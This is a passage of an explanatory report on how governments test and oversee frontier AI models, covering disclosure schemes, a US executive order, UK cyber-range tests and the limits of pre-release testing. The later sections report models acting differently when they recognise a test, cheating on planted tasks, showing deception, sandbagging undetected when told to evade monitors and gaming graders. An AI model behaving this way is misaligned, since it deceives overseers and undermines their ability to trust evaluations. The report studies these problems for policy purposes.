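# Safety Testing or Full Transparency: How Governments Can Oversee Frontier AI When Companies Hold the Expertise

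## What are safety testing and full transparency?

Safety testing and full transparency are two ways for a government to oversee the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. In safety testing, officials or outside specialists test a model, usually shortly before its release, to see whether it can do something dangerous or tends to behave badly. Under full transparency, the company must also disclose how it made the model, what went into it and what its own staff do with it.

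Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can write an essay, repair software or operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Because the frontier keeps moving, laws need a fixed marker for it, and lawmakers have often chosen the computing power used in training. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Computing power is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is a rough marker because it measures how much computation went into training rather than what the model can do.

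### From training to release

Building such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide. The report divides the work into six stages, and each leaves something for an outsider to examine.

| Stage | What the developer does | What an outsider could examine |
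|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers, cleans and filters text, images and other material | Sources and filtering rules |
| Pre-training | Runs the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Plans, computing power, early versions of the model |
| Post-training | Refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, testing as it goes | Training goals, intermediate versions, the company's own test results |
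| System integration | Adds filters, web access and software that lets the model carry out tasks | The model with and without its safeguards |
| Deployment | Puts the system to use, inside the company or outside it | Records of internal use; the finished system |
| Monitoring and updates | Collects feedback, fixes faults, trains further | Incident reports, evidence of misuse, changed versions |

In practice the stages overlap, and deployment happens in two steps. A company can release a model to its own staff, called internal deployment, well before it offers the model to anyone else. "Pre-deployment testing" nearly always means testing before the outside release, by which time the model may have been writing the company's code for weeks.

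Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows the sequence. The company saved "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which helps testers see what the model can do without restrictions. Early signs of unusual ability worried the developers, so for the first time they held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. The company gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work, although neither the law nor Anthropic's own safety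 policy required this limit.

An outsider's view of this model would have depended heavily on when they tested it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during internal use, after the 24-hour review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions than the one that partners received. A tester with access only to the final version would have seen a better-behaved model than the one Anthropic's staff had been working with.

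A developer can also release the same model in more than one form. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It released the same model to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Testing one form would not show whether the other was safe to release.

### A scale of disclosure

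Disclosure comes in degrees, and much confusion in this debate comes from people using one word for all of them. A five-step scale helps to tell them apart.

The lowest level of transparency is a published summary. Developers commonly release a "system card" with a major model, describing the tests they ran and what they concluded. The card for Mythos Preview is frank about some problems. Anthropic reports that its models had, on rare occasions, taken clearly disallowed actions, and that it had discovered oversights late in its own evaluation process. But the company decides what to include. The card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, which is too vague for a reader to work out what the model had learned from.

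A confidential report to a regulator is one step up. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* described what such a report might contain. Their "training run report" would list all the company's evaluations and their results, including tests of the model's skill at hacking or weapon design. It would also give the amount of computing power and the number, type and location of the chips. The company would send fuller versions as work went on, ideally starting a month before training began, with another at least a month before release. The scheme was voluntary and cheap, since a policy manager and two specialists could have run it.

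The next step is access to the model itself, which lets the regulator or a testing body put its own questions to the model instead of reading the company's account. Black-box testers see only the model's answers, while white-box testers can also examine its internal workings. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is an example of this step. President Trump signed it in June 2026, and it provides for voluntary government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares certain models with other partners.

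Mulani and Whittlestone argue that a government with access to a model still needs a report from the company, and their reasons still hold. The company may have run tests that the government lacks the skill or staff to repeat. Officials cannot learn some facts, such as how much computing power went into training, by using the model. The company can also report while the model is still in training, before there is a finished version to test. They also acknowledge that a report does not replace access, because officials may notice things in the model that the company left out of its report or never saw.

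A fourth step opens up the inputs and the company's internal systems: training data, code, experiments, and records of what the model does for staff. Regulators of other industries have similar powers. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation authorities may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. For AI, one detailed design comes from the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Axios, in *First look* (2026), summarised the proposal's aim as delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the version it calls "filtered transparency", the plan has researchers and their computers work inside a guarded boundary alongside American and Chinese auditors. Three things may leave: redacted reports that both sides have approved; the researchers themselves; and the model's weights, the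 numbers produced by training that make up the model, which may go only to the data centres that serve customers.

The highest step is to publish nearly all research, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends. Code, algorithms and experimental results would become public almost at once, and any member of the public could buy computing time to run experiments on a half-trained model. Even this "full" transparency has an exception, intended to prevent theft of the model. No human inside or outside the company could directly view the weights or certain datasets, and a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out.

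### Telling the regulator and telling the public

The scale measures how much a company reveals, but not to whom. Disclosure to regulators means that a public authority receives non-public information or access, which it may keep confidential. Public transparency means that anyone can look. A company can show its training code to an official without losing its lead over competitors, provided the official's computers are secure, but it would lose that lead by publishing the code. The advantage of publication is that thousands of specialists can examine the evidence, while a confidential file may have only a handful of readers, some of whom lack the expertise to understand it. A call for "full transparency" is therefore hard to assess unless it names the audience.

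Kolt and colleagues propose one intermediate position, which is to sort information by who receives it. Details of training runs, such as a model's architecture, data and computing power, would go only to government. Information about safety evaluations, incidents and protective measures would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. They admit that the line between the two categories is hard to draw. A technique for making a model behave as intended is a safety measure, but it may also be a commercial advantage.

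### The public bodies

Three public bodies recur throughout this subject, and they differ most in what they can compel.

CAISI is the US government's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), interpreted the change as a sign of the Trump administration's preference for innovation. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

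The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches through close collaboration with them. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

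The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able, through this office, to request documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### From pledges to law

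In 2023, developers were publishing less about their frontier models. OpenAI had released GPT-4 without the computing and design details that developers used to publish, as Mulani and Whittlestone observed, and governments responded by asking for promises. Three leading companies pledged to give Britain early access to their models, and several told the White House that they would report their systems' abilities and limits. President Biden's order that autumn required companies to report some of this to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies also wrote their own rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and they found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents,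 and the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August. The US federal government still relies on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

Few people in this debate want only tests or only disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that itself evaluates models for dangerous abilities, wrote in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is probably necessary but not sufficient. It also asked for tests before widespread internal use, tighter security, published company policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and it accepted that openness sometimes weakens security. The British government has proposed a similar combination. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement under which developers would be open about the risks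 they know of and independent experts could check how developers manage them.

People disagree about whether governments should rely mainly on safety testing or on transparency, and much of the disagreement depends on where they expect harm to come from. Carmakers crash-test a car before sale because the danger begins when people drive it. If the main threat from AI is similarly that customers will misuse a released model, then a good test at release catches most of the problems that matter. Testing also lets officials see the result for themselves instead of taking the company's word. METR thinks the comparison with cars is wrong because AI can cause harm before release. A thief can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it in secret, and the model can misbehave during training. A regulator worried about those cases needs to see inside the company long before there is a product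 to test.

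## How do governments test frontier models before release?

The American and British governments test unreleased models by agreement with the companies that make them. Britain set up UK AISI for this purpose in 2023. The United States reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, through the body now called CAISI. In 2026 it added a second procedure, which is largely secret and led by the National Security Agency (NSA). The new procedure covers only the danger that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

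### How Mythos Preview led to an executive order

The second procedure grew out of Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of software flaws, some decades old, and the company's Project Glasswing let technology vendors use the model to find and fix such flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

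The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. These government test results helped to counter the view that the model's restricted release was a publicity move, which Ball and Frazier (2026) recall some people holding in *Kicking the Tires*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

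The Trump administration had resisted safety measures for AI, but by early May it was considering several. Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments used. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI* described another plan, for a formal review of new models before public release, reportedly based on the British system. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It invites developers to take part voluntarily.

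### The procedure step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the new procedure. In the Federal Register text, it has four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, which is a standard way of measuring a model's hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
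2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. They include the National Cyber Director, who advises the president, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
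4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the first release to partners rather than from the public launch. If a company releases a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, officials could have it long before the public does.

The order gives officials no new power to act on what they find. It sets no standard that a model must meet before release, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a model proved alarmingly good at hacking, the government would learn of it early and have time to prepare, but the developer could still release the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

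### The unpublished framework

The order left the practical terms to a "voluntary framework", which officials finished by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The framework was supposed to cover how the government will protect the models it receives and who the trusted partners will be. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The order does not classify the framework, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

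Much of what outsiders know about the voluntary US tests comes from officials' brief remarks and from leaks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure only hacking ability. Officials also told companies at a meeting that they would review only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control, and not open ones that anyone can download. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* attributes this to people familiar with the meeting.

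According to TechCentral.ie, open models are probably exempt because of competition with China. The exemption leaves a gap, because open models have not been far behind closed ones in hacking ability. The AI Security Institute put the lag at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and later found it had narrowed. It cautioned that this does not show whether open models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump in ability.

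While officials were still writing the framework, the administration used stronger methods. It shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). In late June it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, and OpenAI limited the release for two weeks. The US government had never before asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026).

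A White House official nevertheless told CNBC that participation is voluntary and that the government does not approve releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. This accurately describes the order, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its main products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse a test.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI's older arrangement continues alongside the new one. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and do related research. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. Officials do not block releases, but their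 reviews could influence how and when a model reaches the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies two weaknesses in the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to tell the public about the testing. The 2026 agreements reduced the first problem, but the second soon got worse. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

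### One test in detail

Britain has published much more about its methods. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The designers of earlier British ranges planted a weak route for models to find. They planted none in Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, so models had to find their own way in.

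The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. It has separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own system of user accounts. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. The testers told them to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research zone's main administrator account, and gave them no further help. Anyone who has this scrambled password can take control of that zone's Windows computers.

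| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. Both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, running experiments to test them and building their own tools, which no model had done on the institute's earlier ranges.

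The most important limitation UK AISI lists for this result is a setup error. A badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking through the outer machines. The test therefore shows that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold in it, but not that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

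Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders. The testers had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search.

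UK AISI also deliberately tested the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. An ordinary customer who asked the released model to attack a company would encounter refusals and filters.

The test probably understated the models' ability because they had no internet access and no human to guide them. Better software tools or a larger budget might also have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

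The institute's runs with GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI published its system card for the model on 17 November. If the runs had revealed something new to OpenAI, the company would have had only four days to deal with it before publishing the card. The public learned the result two weeks after the launch.

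### What testing has achieved

Government tests have given the public a reason to believe companies' warnings about their own products. UK AISI, unlike Anthropic, had no commercial interest in describing Mythos Preview as extraordinarily powerful. The Zero Energy result similarly supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the top category on its own cyber risk scale. One criterion for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction alone, and the range tested exactly that ability.

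The results also help defenders. After the Zero Energy report, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. The British government says in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that UK AISI helps companies find and repair weaknesses in their systems before many people use them.

It is harder to show that a government test has changed a release. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra checks on anyone who wanted broader access. These measures came after UK AISI's test, but OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" itself, so the test may not have been the cause.

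The clearest example of testing that stopped a release comes from a company. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

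This episode supports testing, because it shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch over a bad result. It is weaker evidence for government testing, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. The new American framework covers only hacking, so tests under it would not have covered either fault.

### The case for voluntary, narrow testing

Ball and Frazier argued for a voluntary scheme a month before President Trump signed the order. Their first reason is that a president probably cannot force a company to hand over a model without a new law. The most likely existing basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The act includes a power to gather information from companies, but Congress intended that power for tasks such as finding weak points in supply chains, so courts might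 well reject its use to obtain an AI model. A voluntary scheme avoids that risk and can start immediately.

They also think companies have good reasons to agree. They imagine a developer releasing a model with strong hacking skills a few days before an election. If someone then attacked election systems, the public would blame the developer, and would blame it more if it had avoided a government test. Two or three weeks of testing is a small burden compared with that blame, and cooperation may also persuade Congress that stricter rules are unnecessary.

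Early warning is useful because the government can act on it. In Ball and Frazier's plan, CAISI would pass its findings to CISA. If CISA's director judged that a serious incident was likely soon, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help states, cities and businesses check and repair their systems.

The best argument for testing hacking before other dangers is that a cyber range gives a fairly definite result, since a model either recovers the password or does not. The danger can also be partly reduced without stopping the model, by repairing the software it could attack.

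The plan's weakness is that it depends on consent, which Ball and Frazier call its biggest "if". The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The government's early access to sensitive material also creates a risk, because a collection of unreleased models and information about their weaknesses would attract spies and thieves.

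### Objections to a secret standard

Many critics of the American procedure object to how the government has organised testing more than to testing itself. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that nobody outside the process can tell how it works. A developer cannot predict whether its model will count as covered, because the threshold is secret. Nobody has explained when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. About 100 organisations have early access to restricted models, but the government has not published its criteria for choosing them. Companies also have no clear way to appeal a decision.

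Secrecy may also discourage companies from volunteering. Firms that were not at the White House briefing may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The government has good reason to classify some of this. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which weaknesses worry the government, and developers could train their models to get the desired score. De Mooy's proposal allows for some secrecy. She points out that export rules have long stated publicly which encryption products need a licence, based on key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The government could similarly publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and the outcome, and still classify the technical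 findings.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. No outside specialist can catch a mistake. The author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have government funding and secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts.

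The Zero Energy test illustrates her concern. Specialists designed the range and other specialists reviewed it, yet a faulty router setting still gave the models a head start. Outsiders can allow for the error because UK AISI published it. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could lead the NSA to misjudge a model, and nobody outside government could correct it.

Others think the framework is too narrow. From what has leaked, it leaves out many of the main AI safety concerns, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A model that passed the hacking test could still deceive its developer or help someone make a biological weapon.

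### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and added that these were American companies. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

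The American argument has some force. If a model can find serious flaws in government networks, each additional organisation that holds it is another possible source of a leak, and the US government wants to repair its own systems first. But the whole testing period may last only a few days, so if the two governments test one after the other, the second may get the model too late for its findings to affect the release. UK AISI had already confirmed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April, before Washington had its own procedure for such models.

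The request lasted only a few weeks. The administration reversed it in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A month later, UK AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The institute still has no guarantee of receiving the next model, because its access depends on the companies' consent and the White House has shown that it can persuade them to refuse.

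## What can a test before release fail to show?

Even a government that received every frontier model on time would get incomplete answers from testing them, partly because of limits that apply to any tester. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. A model that behaves well in a test may also not continue to do so once people are using it.

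### A score is a minimum

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a weak model's.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore each one to work out its rules and goal. The same models have taken it under two well-documented setups, which makes it useful here even though it is not a safety test.

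In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. With the model unchanged, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

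ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, now reports results from both kinds of setup. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

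Scores on the standard setup also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98% on the adapted one. The same model could therefore score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, and the highest-scoring run cost half as much as the lowest-scoring one. The testers were limited by how well they knew which settings suited the model, not by money, and its developer knew those settings best.

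ARC Prize treats the two setups as measuring different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A safety regulator mainly needs the adapted result, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best.

The number of attempts also changes the result. UK AISI reports the average success rate on a single attempt at its capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI counts a task in its own set as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If a model succeeds one time in ten, the first method gives 10% and the second about 72%. Both figures are correct, but an attacker who can keep trying cares about the second. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers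 who report the same benchmark may also have used different versions, tools or settings.

Testers can do a good deal to raise the minimum capability that a test establishes. They can ask the developer for its best settings, allow more attempts and use a version without safeguards, as UK AISI did in its Zero Energy test. But they rarely know how far they are from the model's maximum capability, and someone may find a better setup after the release.

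### Abilities that outgrow the tests

When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%, according to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that by mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%. Part of this rise came from a switch to an adapted setup, but on the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The designers had expected models to keep needing more moves than people, even in games the models could solve, but in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

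A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. This can happen well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test demands, so a score of 65% may be the highest possible.

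Saturation, when models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them, confused the debate over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 such benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into an attack.

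The difference did not show at first because many early comparisons used tests that were nearly saturated, and some testers had worked with an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Newer, harder tests revealed it. A government that had relied on the older tests or the early version could have concluded in April that the two models were about equally dangerous.

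*Claude Mythos #3*, an earlier issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, disputes that the model broke the trend. It argues that the model was roughly what one should expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. If so, officials who knew the model's size in advance might have been less surprised than officials who had only old test scores.

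Epoch AI found no public benchmark that was still hard enough to test the other half of hacking, finding unknown flaws, so it turned to evidence from real use. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily checked networking tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that its advantage over earlier models was unclear.

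Another weakness of old tests is that their answers may have leaked into a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, another test of exploit development. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test confirmed the old result, which could not rule out memorisation on its own.

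The usual remedy is to keep writing harder tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the institute has been doing this since 2023. But the work is slow, and a new test may not stay hard for long, as Zero Energy showed.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as a driver may slow down near a speed camera.

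Researchers have two ways to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. They can look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, or use interpretability tools to look for signs of the idea in its internal activity. The second method finds cases that the first misses. Anthropic used both on Mythos Preview. Its internal measurements suggested that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

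Later models show more of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's November system card, which cheema (2026) analyses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

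| Model | Share of audit transcripts with a high awareness score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview. A high score here means 6 or more out of 10. The judging model gives a high score only when the internal evidence links awareness of the test to something the tested model chose to do. It gives a score between 2 and 5 when there are signs of awareness but no such link.

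Even so, a regulator can't tell from a rate whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. The choice could be as harmless as telling the user that the situation looks like a test. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would need one to decide how much to discount the good results.

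A small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), tried to measure the effect directly. It gave two Claude models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, both with and without an opening sentence in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

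The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The chart covers one comparison, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working that out itself. But a second observation supports the same conclusion. Planted traps alone would have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it was, because it cheated very little on most of the researcher's traps but took shortcuts on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have a loophole.

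A model that knows it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by deliberately doing badly. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without detection, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that the model could hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

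Reading a model's reasoning may become a less useful check. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it "metagaming", and its researchers warn that this reasoning may not stay readable in what the model writes.

One way to make it harder for a model to recognise a test is to make the test more realistic. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, which a model should find harder to tell from real work because they began as real work. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another approach, which Anthropic tried with Mythos Preview, is to suppress the model's internal signals of awareness that it is being tested and run the test again. If the model behaves worse when those signals are weaker, awareness was improving its results. This method depends on having found the right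 signals.

### What 10,000 clean runs allow

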